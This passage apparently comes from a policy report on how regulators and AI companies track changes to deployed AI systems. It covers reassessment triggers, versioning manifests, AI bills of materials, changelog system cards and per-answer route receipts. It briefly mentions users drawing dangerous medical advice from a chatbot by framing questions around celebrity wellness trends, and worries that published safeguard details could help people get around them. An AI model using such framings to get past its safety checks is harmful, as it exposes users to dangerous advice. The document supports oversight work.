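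The September 2025 edition of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework requires a risk assessment for the first external deployment of a new frontier model. Later versions need another assessment if they have meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance. This wording fits a retrained model, and perhaps a model with new tools, but it fits a weakened filter poorly because weakening a filter makes misuse easier without improving the model's performance.

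None of these triggers mentions a system prompt or a router by name, and none sets a number for how much a safeguard may weaken. Vague wording lets a company respond to changes its staff did not foresee, but it also makes it hard for outsiders to show that the company should have reassessed a product and didn't.

### AlienChat, ChatGPT in Italy and Clearview AI

The boundary between model and system also affects who answers for harm when different companies make the parts. A Chinese court convicted the developers of the chat application AlienChat of producing obscene materials. Sun and colleagues report that the court placed the fault with the system's developer rather than the underlying model's developer because it found that system-level components had elicited the material.

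A rule based only on the weights would have assigned responsibility to the wrong company here. The model's developer did not choose how the application used its model, and the people who did could have caused the same harm without changing any weights. But AlienChat is a criminal case about particular defendants, and it doesn't establish that application developers are always responsible. A court might decide differently if a model produced illegal material in an application whose developers had done nothing to encourage it.

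In 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered a halt to ChatGPT, saying that the collection and processing of personal data to train GPT-3.5, the model behind the service at the time, violated the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. OpenAI restored the service after adding disclosures for users. Sun and colleagues see a possible regulatory gap, because the order and the remedy applied to the service, while the disputed data may have remained embedded in the model.

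That criticism is fair as far as the training data goes. But the authority had also objected that users received too little information and that OpenAI did not check their ages, and changes to the service could fix both problems. So a regulator has to identify which layer each problem lies in, because a new privacy notice doesn't change the weights and retraining the model wouldn't verify anyone's age.

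Sun and colleagues also discuss Clearview AI, a US company whose facial recognition system drew on up to three billion images. Clearview argued that its algorithm was a neutral component, separate from the database of facial data. It continued to operate in most of the United States but not in the European Union, Canada or Australia. As Sun and colleagues acknowledge, differences in privacy law mainly explain these outcomes, so the case is weak evidence about the boundary between model and system. It does show that a company can use the distinction to argue that the sensitive part of its product lies elsewhere.

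### Approving a class of changes in advance

Medical device makers have had to handle frequent software changes under much stricter supervision. In the United States, a manufacturer must normally file a new submission with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. For software that improves with retraining, this could mean a new submission for every useful update.

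Congress gave manufacturers another option in December 2022, the predetermined change control plan. The manufacturer submits the plan with the device, and the FDA reviews both together. The agency's December 2024 guidance on AI-enabled devices describes three parts. The first is a description of the planned modifications. The second is a protocol for how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain, test and release each modification, including the results it must achieve. The third is an impact assessment, which weighs the benefits and risks of the changes. Once the FDA has authorized the plan, the manufacturer can make the covered changes without a new submission, as long as it follows the protocol and the device keeps its intended use.

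Suppose a program flags X-rays for urgent review when its score exceeds 0.40. The plan allows the manufacturer to move this threshold between 0.30 and 0.45, as long as the program still catches at least 95 percent of urgent cases in a fixed test. The manufacturer can move it to 0.43 without a new submission if the program then catches 96 percent, but can't release the change under the plan if it catches only 94 percent. A threshold of 0.50 falls outside the plan whatever the test result.

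The AI Act has a similar provision for high-risk systems. A change is not a substantial modification if the provider planned it and documented it in the initial conformity assessment. This helps explain why the recalibrated risk score in Schnurr's hospital probably needed no new assessment. The example also shows a weakness of such plans, because a vendor can test its own product thoroughly and still miss the effect on another vendor's alarm.

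The approach is harder to apply to chat assistants because a change control plan depends on an agency that reviews the product before sale. Neither the European rules for general-purpose models nor the California and New York acts require an agency to approve a model before release. A chat provider could still list the changes to its prompt or classifiers that it will make without a full reassessment, but it would be approving its own plan.

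The table applies the rules to six changes. "Unclear" means that a rule's wording supports more than one answer. For a device with an authorized FDA plan, the answers in the first five rows would depend mainly on whether the plan covers the change.

| Change | EU rules for models with systemic risk, with the Code | EU rules for high-risk systems | California and New York | Company policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
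| Provider retrains the weights and keeps the name | Same model, but a new report if the case for accepting the risks no longer holds | New assessment if unplanned and if it affects compliance or purpose | New report if "substantially modified"; large developers set the criteria | Yes, if capability rises enough |
| Provider rewrites the system prompt | Unclear; depends on whether the risk assessment relied on the old prompt | Same test as for retraining | Unclear; depends on the developer's criteria and the meaning of "model" | Unclear; no policy names prompts |
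| Provider weakens a classifier | Probably, if safeguards become materially less effective | Same test as for retraining | Unclear whether a new report is due; may breach the developer's framework | OpenAI: probably; Anthropic: next regular report; Google DeepMind: unclear |
| Provider makes a classifier stricter | Probably not | Unclear; extra false alarms could affect required accuracy | Probably not | Probably not |
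| Provider changes the router or fallback | Unclear; duties attach to each model | Same test as for retraining | Unclear | OpenAI: only if earlier reports no longer fit; others: unclear |
| Another company builds a product on the model | No new model provider unless the company also modifies the model significantly | The company becomes the provider if it gives the system a high-risk purpose | No report from a company that only builds on the model | The developer's policy doesn't bind the other company |

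## How could a whole system be given a version number?

A rule that requires a new assessment after a change is hard to apply if nobody can show that anything changed. Two proposals from 2026 would help. One is a manifest, a list that fixes the version of every part of a system. The other is a route receipt, a short record of the model, tools and safeguards used to produce one answer.

### The versioning gap

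Programmers solved a similar problem for ordinary software with the lockfile. A modern program relies on libraries written by other people, and those libraries rely on still others. A lockfile lists the exact version of each one, so anyone who installs the program from it gets the same versions and can return to them later.

Cesarano and Monperrus (2026), of the KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, write in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* that AI systems lack an equivalent, and call this the "versioning gap". They think an operator should be able to identify, rebuild and go back to any configuration it once ran.

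One obstacle is that the parts depend on each other in ways that no file records. An adapter works properly only with the exact base model it was trained on. A search index works only with the embedding model that built it. An embedding model turns text into lists of numbers so that software can find similar passages. If an operator updates the embedding model without rebuilding the index, the assistant retrieves worse passages, but no error message appears.

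Cesarano and Monperrus describe a hypothetical company whose assistant begins to give worse answers. Within the same two weeks, the company had rebuilt the search index, tightened a filter and edited the system prompt, while its dashboards showed normal speed and error rates. Overlapping changes caused much the same confusion in Claude Code in 2026.

They propose a lockfile for the whole AI system. It would fix each part as an exact copy or a dated snapshot and state which parts need each other, so that software could reject incompatible combinations. Software would also have to write most of the file, because a typical set of 48 open-source projects pulled in 11,508 packages when the two researchers put it together.

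Parts that belong to another company are harder to pin to one version. A developer who builds on someone else's model can record the version she wants, but she can enforce that choice only if she or a neutral registry has a copy. Neither has a copy of a closed model, so Cesarano and Monperrus want contracts in which the provider commits to a cryptographically bound snapshot of what it serves.

Developers can choose a dated snapshot on the API, so Cesarano and Monperrus overstate the problem when they write that customers have no version to select. The study of GPT-4 that they cite compared two such snapshots. Their point does hold for retired snapshots and for the parts of the system that a snapshot doesn't keep constant.

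### A manifest for the shop owner's assistant

Suppose the company behind the shop owner's assistant kept a manifest. The names and values below are invented. A hash is a short code that software computes from a file's contents, and changing a single character changes the code.

| Part | System version 5.2.0 | System version 5.3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Large model | `atlas-large-0901`, hash `c81f` | Same |
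| Fallback model | `atlas-small-0615`, hash `07ad` | Same |
| System prompt | Hash `5e92` | Hash `b3d4` |
| Input classifier | Version 14, threshold 0.40 | Same |
| Output classifier | Version 9, threshold 0.55 | Same |
| Router rules | Version 22 | Same |
| Tools | Web search, August 2026 version | Same |
| Sampling defaults | Temperature 1.0, medium effort | Same |
| Serving software | Build 1187 | Same |

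Between the two versions, an employee added a sentence to the system prompt telling the assistant to recommend a backup before any software update. The prompt's hash no longer matched the one listed for 5.2.0, so the company's release software wrote a new manifest with a new system version. The weights and the model version stayed the same. If the shop owner asks her question before and after the release and only the second answer mentions a backup, she can tell from the system version that the product changed. Anyone with access to the manifest can see that the change was in the prompt.

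The company can also check the hash while the product is running. *Recursive Governance*, a 2026 framework for controlling AI agents, recommends a registry of approved prompts. At every call, software would compare the running prompt's hash with the registered one and suspend the agent if they differ. Such a check might have caught the unauthorized edits that xAI blamed for Grok's racist posts in 2025, as long as the person who made them could not also change the registry.

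A manifest has to name exact parts. For Fable 5's apps, it would have to list the fallback as "Opus 4.8" rather than "the most recent Opus model", and moving to the next Opus would create a new system version.

The manifest should also record which combinations the company has tested. The output classifier's threshold of 0.55 may suit only the current large model, since another model may phrase its answers differently. If the manifest ties that threshold to `atlas-large-0901`, the release software can require a new test when the weights change.

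The company can list a dated copy of its own document database as well, but the open web stays out of reach.

### Bills of materials

The existing document most similar to a manifest is the software bill of materials (SBOM), a list of the components in a piece of software. A company can use SBOMs to find which of its products contain a library with a newly discovered flaw. Two widely used formats are SPDX, from the Linux Foundation, and CycloneDX, from the security organization OWASP. Both now have extensions for AI.

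*Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (Rajbahadur, Gallaba and colleagues, 2025) describes how an open working group of more than 90 contributors wrote the SPDX extension. The group considered 103 fields and added 36, which appeared in SPDX 3.0 in April 2024. The new fields cover a model's version, license, architecture, training and known risks, as well as the origin and contents of datasets. The group valued adoption over completeness, so it made only five of the fields for AI models mandatory.

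In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026), made up of national cybersecurity agencies, published minimum elements for an AI bill of materials. The list has separate entries for "system version" and "model version", a distinction most product names don't make. Another entry gives the date of the latest update to any part of the system. The agencies also ask for a hash of the model and a description of security controls, such as input and output filters.

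The list has no entry for the system prompt or the routing rules. It also leaves the producer to decide when a system gets a new version. If the producer assigns no version, whoever writes the bill of materials records it as unknown. The guidance is voluntary.

*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) proposes an "agent bill of materials" that would add the system prompt, the agent's initial memory and the outside tool servers it connects to. Outsiders can't hash the weights of a closed model, so the provider would issue a certificate that ties the model's name to a versioned API endpoint. Customers would still have to trust the provider, but they could hold it to a specific promise.

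A system's manifest needs to list settings, such as classifier thresholds and the default reasoning effort, as well as components, because the components alone don't determine how the system behaves.

### Red Hat's system card with a changelog

Red Hat, a company that sells open-source software, would add a history of changes. Five of its employees, Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprints of Trust*, propose a system card that software can read and that the company updates with every release. Their example is an invented health chatbot with this changelog:

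| System version | Change | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | First public release | Major |
| 1.2 | "Adjusted model parameters to reduce latency" | Minor |
| 1.3 | New instructions for a separate safety model, and a new line in the system prompt | Minor |

The company made the last change after users obtained dangerous medical advice by framing their questions around celebrity wellness trends. The entry for 1.3 identifies the hazard as ASH-2025-0142, lists the parts of the system that changed, and links to an incident report.

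The entry for 1.2 shows how a changelog can mislead. "Model parameters" could mean settings or weights, and according to the entry, no safety components were affected. If the company had changed the weights, the chatbot could have become less safe even with every filter intact. A hash of the weights would remove the ambiguity, and a test result would support the claim about safety.

### A receipt for each answer

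A manifest describes the product, but two people using the same version can still get answers from different models. Schmalbach argues that each answer should come with its own record. In May 2026, he proposed a route receipt that would show which path a request took without revealing the model's private reasoning or the router's formulas.

The sample below applies his schema to the shop owner's answer, which a fallback model wrote after a classifier flagged the first draft. The identifiers and values are again invented.

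| Field | Required? | Sample value |
|---|---|---|
| `schema_version` | Yes | `route-receipt.v0.1` |
| `receipt_id` | Yes | `r-20931` |
| `request_id` | Yes | `q-88410` |
| `served_at` | Yes | November 12, 2026, 14:03 UTC |
| `requested_model` | No | `atlas-chat` |
| `resolved_model` | No | `atlas-small-0615` |
| `model_identifier_type` | Yes | `router` |
| `fallback` | Yes | Occurred, from `atlas-large-0901` to `atlas-small-0615`, reason `moderation_refusal` |
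| `safety` | Yes | `intervened` |
| `tools` | No | Web search, one call |
| `region_class` | Yes | `provider_default` |
| `completion_status` | Yes | `complete` |
| `redactions` | Yes | Safety category hidden for safety reasons, visible to auditors |
| `provider_extensions` | No | System version 5.3.0 |

Other optional fields cover the service tier, reasoning effort, whether the software cut the input short, the chain of providers, and how long the company keeps the record.

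The best part of the design is the `redactions` field, which lets a provider hide a detail but requires the receipt to list the hidden field and give a reason, such as privacy, security or a trade secret. The provider can also specify who may see the detail: end users, developers, administrators or auditors. The shop owner might see only the label "fallback used", while an auditor could see which category the classifier had flagged.

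The sample shows several weaknesses in the schema. Neither model field is mandatory, so a receipt can be valid without naming the model that answered. The list of safeguard actions includes blocking and rewriting an answer, but not handing the request to another model. The schema also has no dedicated fields for the system prompt, the classifier version or the temperature. The last row of the sample fixes much of this by giving the system version in the space for provider extensions, so anyone with access to the manifest for 5.3.0 can look up the rest.

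Schmalbach illustrates the benefit with a fictional legal software company whose product leaves an exception out of a contract summary. The receipt shows no fallback and no drop in service tier. It also shows that the company's alias pointed to a snapshot from April 18, whereas the company had tested one from March 2. The engineers still have to find out whether the newer model caused the error, but they can rule out several other explanations at once.

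The eight platforms and serving programs in Schmalbach's survey offered parts of such a receipt, but none offered a portable version. Anthropic's API, for example, returned the assigned service tier and details of web searches but no full account of a fallback. The documentation for Google's and Microsoft's clouds described routing settings but no record of the route a request took. Two open-source serving programs, vLLM and SGLang, gave logs or metrics to their operators but no receipt to users. The survey included only platforms that documented at least one relevant feature, so a broader one would probably find such features less often.

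### When a change deserves a new major version

Software developers commonly number releases in the form major.minor.patch, a convention called semantic versioning. *Reining in an Agentic Harness for High Energy Physics* (2026) defines a new major number as signaling an interface change that is incompatible with earlier versions. A program written for version 2 may stop working with version 3, and the programmer usually finds out from an error.

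This convention works poorly for a chat assistant because the assistant accepts and returns text whatever its provider changes. Some developers instead classify changes by type. *AgentOrchestra* (2025), a research framework for groups of AI agents, automatically assigns major, minor and patch numbers to prompts and tools based on the type of change. Red Hat's example treats a prompt edit as minor. But the claude.ai system prompt prevented most of Fable 5.1's failures on harmful requests, so removing it would not be a minor change.

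A better rule is to base the version number on the measured effect of a change. The provider sets limits in advance for important measures, such as harmful answers and mistaken refusals. It then runs a regression test, which compares the old and new versions on the same kinds of requests. A change that moves any measure past its limit gets a new major number, whichever part of the system the provider changed. Any other change gets a new minor number.

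This takes a lot of prompts when failures are rare. Suppose the old version gives harmful answers to 0.5 percent of test requests, close to Fable 5.1's rate on claude.ai, and the provider wants to detect a rise to 1 percent. The usual formula for the number of prompts per version is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p₁*(1 − *p₁*) + *p₂*(1 − *p₂*)] ÷ (*p₂* − *p₁*)².

Here *p₁* is the old rate, 0.005, and *p₂* is the new one, 0.01. The value 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5 percent, and 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real rise of this size. The square of their sum is about 7.85, the bracket is 0.004975 + 0.0099 = 0.014875, and the divisor is 0.005² = 0.000025. The result is about 4,670, so each version needs roughly 4,700 independent prompts. A test of that size would typically produce about 23 harmful answers from the old version and 47 from the new one.

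| Old rate | New rate | Prompts per version |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | About 430 |
| 0.5% | 1% | About 4,700 |
| 0.5% | 0.75% | About 15,600 |
| 0.5% | 0.6% | About 86,000 |

A provider can run 4,700 prompts, since Encarnación and colleagues collected 4,812 responses in a week from outside the company. Using the same prompts for both versions reduces the number needed. If every request that failed before still fails, about 1,600 prompts are enough, because the test has to detect only the new failures. The prompts must differ in substance, though, because rewording 50 requests 94 times each does not give 4,700 independent tests.

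The number of prompts needed grows quickly with the amount of detail. Anthropic's harmful requests cover 16 policy areas, and detecting a doubling from 0.5 percent in each area separately would take about 75,000 prompts per version. If the 16 tests are independent, there is also about a one in three chance that at least one shows a rise that isn't real. The provider can demand stronger evidence in each area to reduce this risk, but that requires even more prompts.

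The test can also miss small changes that add up. Five successive prompt edits that each add 0.1 percentage points would double the harmful rate from 0.5 to 1 percent, yet a test of 4,700 prompts would probably miss every one of them. The provider should therefore compare each release with the last major version as well as with the previous release.

A test, especially a small one, can miss a real rise. A stricter rule would count a release as minor only if the provider could show that any rise is smaller than the limit. If the limit is half a percentage point and the true rate stays at 0.5 percent, this would take about 3,100 prompts per version, so the 4,700 would be enough.

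Ordinary quality monitoring isn't sensitive enough for this job. Badagi and colleagues recommend running prompt tests every day and flagging a prompt when its score falls by more than 5 percent in a week. That would catch a badly broken prompt but miss a rise in harmful answers from 0.5 to 1 percent, which lowers the share of acceptable answers only from 99.5 to 99 percent. Their advice to change one part at a time is more useful, because if a provider replaces the weights and the prompt together, a regression test can show that behavior changed but not which of the two changed it.

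### Too many versions at once

Three models, four effort levels, five system prompts, three sets of classifiers and a switch for web search make 360 configurations. No company could test all of these thoroughly or expect customers to remember their names. But a single system version can cover them all, because the manifest lists the models and the router's rules, and each request's receipt records the path it took.

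*Harness Engineering* (2026), which examined the source code of eleven coding agents, reports that the prompt for OpenAI's Codex is a template with a slot for the style the user chooses, such as friendly or pragmatic. One version of the template can cover both styles. Testing is still difficult because the parts interact, so a provider would have to choose the most common and most dangerous configurations to test and publish which ones it tested.

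A provider may test a new version on a small share of its users, as OpenAI did before the GPT-4o update of April 2025, so the product has no single current version during the test. Each group can have its own system version, shown on its receipts. If a router keeps learning from use, as GPT-5's did at launch, the provider needs to save a dated copy each time it deploys an update. The version numbers might change daily, so users would need the major number more than the rest.

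Personalization is harder to cover with a version number. If an assistant remembers that the shop owner runs an old server, that memory affects the answers she gets just as if she had typed it. The manifest can fix the rule for selecting memories, but the memories themselves are private data and belong outside any public version. The more a product relies on them, the less of its behavior can be explained by its version number.

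### Trade secrets and safeguards

Companies may not want competitors to see their prompts, routing rules and suppliers. The US Commerce Department faced this objection with its rule on connected vehicles. According to Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026), a law firm's note, the draft rule would have required manufacturers to file a bill of materials with the government, but the department dropped that requirement after comments about the sensitivity of the information. Companies now certify that they have checked their supply chains, and keep supporting documents to hand over on request.

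A similar arrangement would suit manifests, with the version number public and the contents available to auditors. Hashes help because they show that a part has changed without revealing what it contains. But an outsider could work out a short value, such as a threshold between 0 and 1, by hashing every plausible candidate and seeing which one matches, so the company would have to mix in a secret random value before hashing.

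Sidhpurwala and colleagues go further and argue that secrecy brings little advantage, because the basic designs of AI models are widely known and the value now lies in applying them well. Their employer's business depends on open-source software, and the argument is weaker for a prompt or a routing rule, which a competitor could copy in minutes. They also make a better, practical suggestion, that the same software can generate a full card for internal use and a shorter one for the public.

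The stronger worry is that people trying to get around a safeguard would learn from the record. Anthropic gave a similar reason for hiding its limit on AI development requests. Schmalbach proposes showing users that a safety measure intervened but withholding thresholds, router scores and filter details. This still reveals something, but no more than a visible fallback notice does.

The system version would give new information about when a safeguard may have changed. This signal would be weak if the number also rose for every new tool and prompt edit, and the provider could publish the details later. Sidhpurwala and colleagues point to open-source software, where publishing code led to faster repairs, and recommend publishing a system's design while sharing filter thresholds only with trusted parties. The comparison is limited because programmers can fix a particular bug for good, but a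 classifier will always miss some harmful requests.

### Cost and indifference

Keeping these records up to date takes work. *AIBoMGen* (2026) reports that few organizations use AI bills of materials, and attributes this to manual upkeep, immature tools and competing formats. Several groups are trying to automate the work. *AIGen* (2026) presents a tool that fills in SPDX documents from development records and uses a language model to help write them, but its developers had not yet tried it on real projects. A route receipt also needs logging, access controls, rules for how long to keep data, and support staff. Schmalbach acknowledges these requirements but points out that providers' systems already contain many of the fields.

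Testing is likely to take more resources than record-keeping. Badagi and colleagues suggest running quick checks on every change and full tests of the product less often, unless an incident or a move to a new model requires a full test sooner. They would also test a safety filter's prompt more heavily than a prompt that only controls formatting.

*Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that a version record does not establish that anyone validated each change. The manifest should therefore link to the test results for the version it describes. Badagi and colleagues want a company to be able to look up the model version, the prompt version, the retrieved documents and the latest test scores for any answer.

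Most people will never look at the version record. Schmalbach concedes that someone asking for a recipe doesn't want to read about service tiers, and he would show casual users at most a small label. The record is for the few who need it, such as a developer whose product has broken or a researcher publishing a benchmark score. Other users may benefit indirectly. Anthropic could have sorted the early complaints about Claude Code more easily if each one had included the system version and effort setting.

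### What companies already use

| Idea | Already in use | Still a proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Manifest | Codex has a file that pairs each model with its prompt | A lockfile for the whole system, from Cesarano and Monperrus |
| AI bill of materials | SPDX 3.0 includes AI fields, and a multinational company has tried them in a case study | Routine use; the G7 elements are voluntary |
| System card with a changelog | Red Hat has published a card for its own chatbot | A common format and shared hazard numbers |
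| Route receipt | Some platforms return parts of one, such as the service tier or the fallback model | The complete receipt, by Schmalbach alone |

The Codex file comes closest to a working manifest at a major AI developer. Codex includes a copy as a backup and downloads newer ones from a server, so OpenAI can change the prompts without releasing a new version of the program. *Harness Engineering* reports that Codex checks whether its copy is current using an ETag, a code that web servers attach to each version of a file. OpenAI therefore already has a version mark that covers these prompts, but it is meant for the software rather than the customer.

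Red Hat issued its card for "Ask Red Hat", a chatbot for its subscribers, and introduced the card as a description of the chatbot's components, data sources, purpose and limits. A provider has therefore used such a card in practice, but a support chatbot has far fewer users and changes to track than ChatGPT or Claude.

The route receipt has the least support. Schmalbach maintains the specification on his own website and writes that it is not an independent standard. He also says he has no live measurements of how often aliases move or fallbacks occur. He suggests sending a fixed set of prompts to moving aliases over time and logging each change, or checking whether receipts would have made past public incidents easier to explain.
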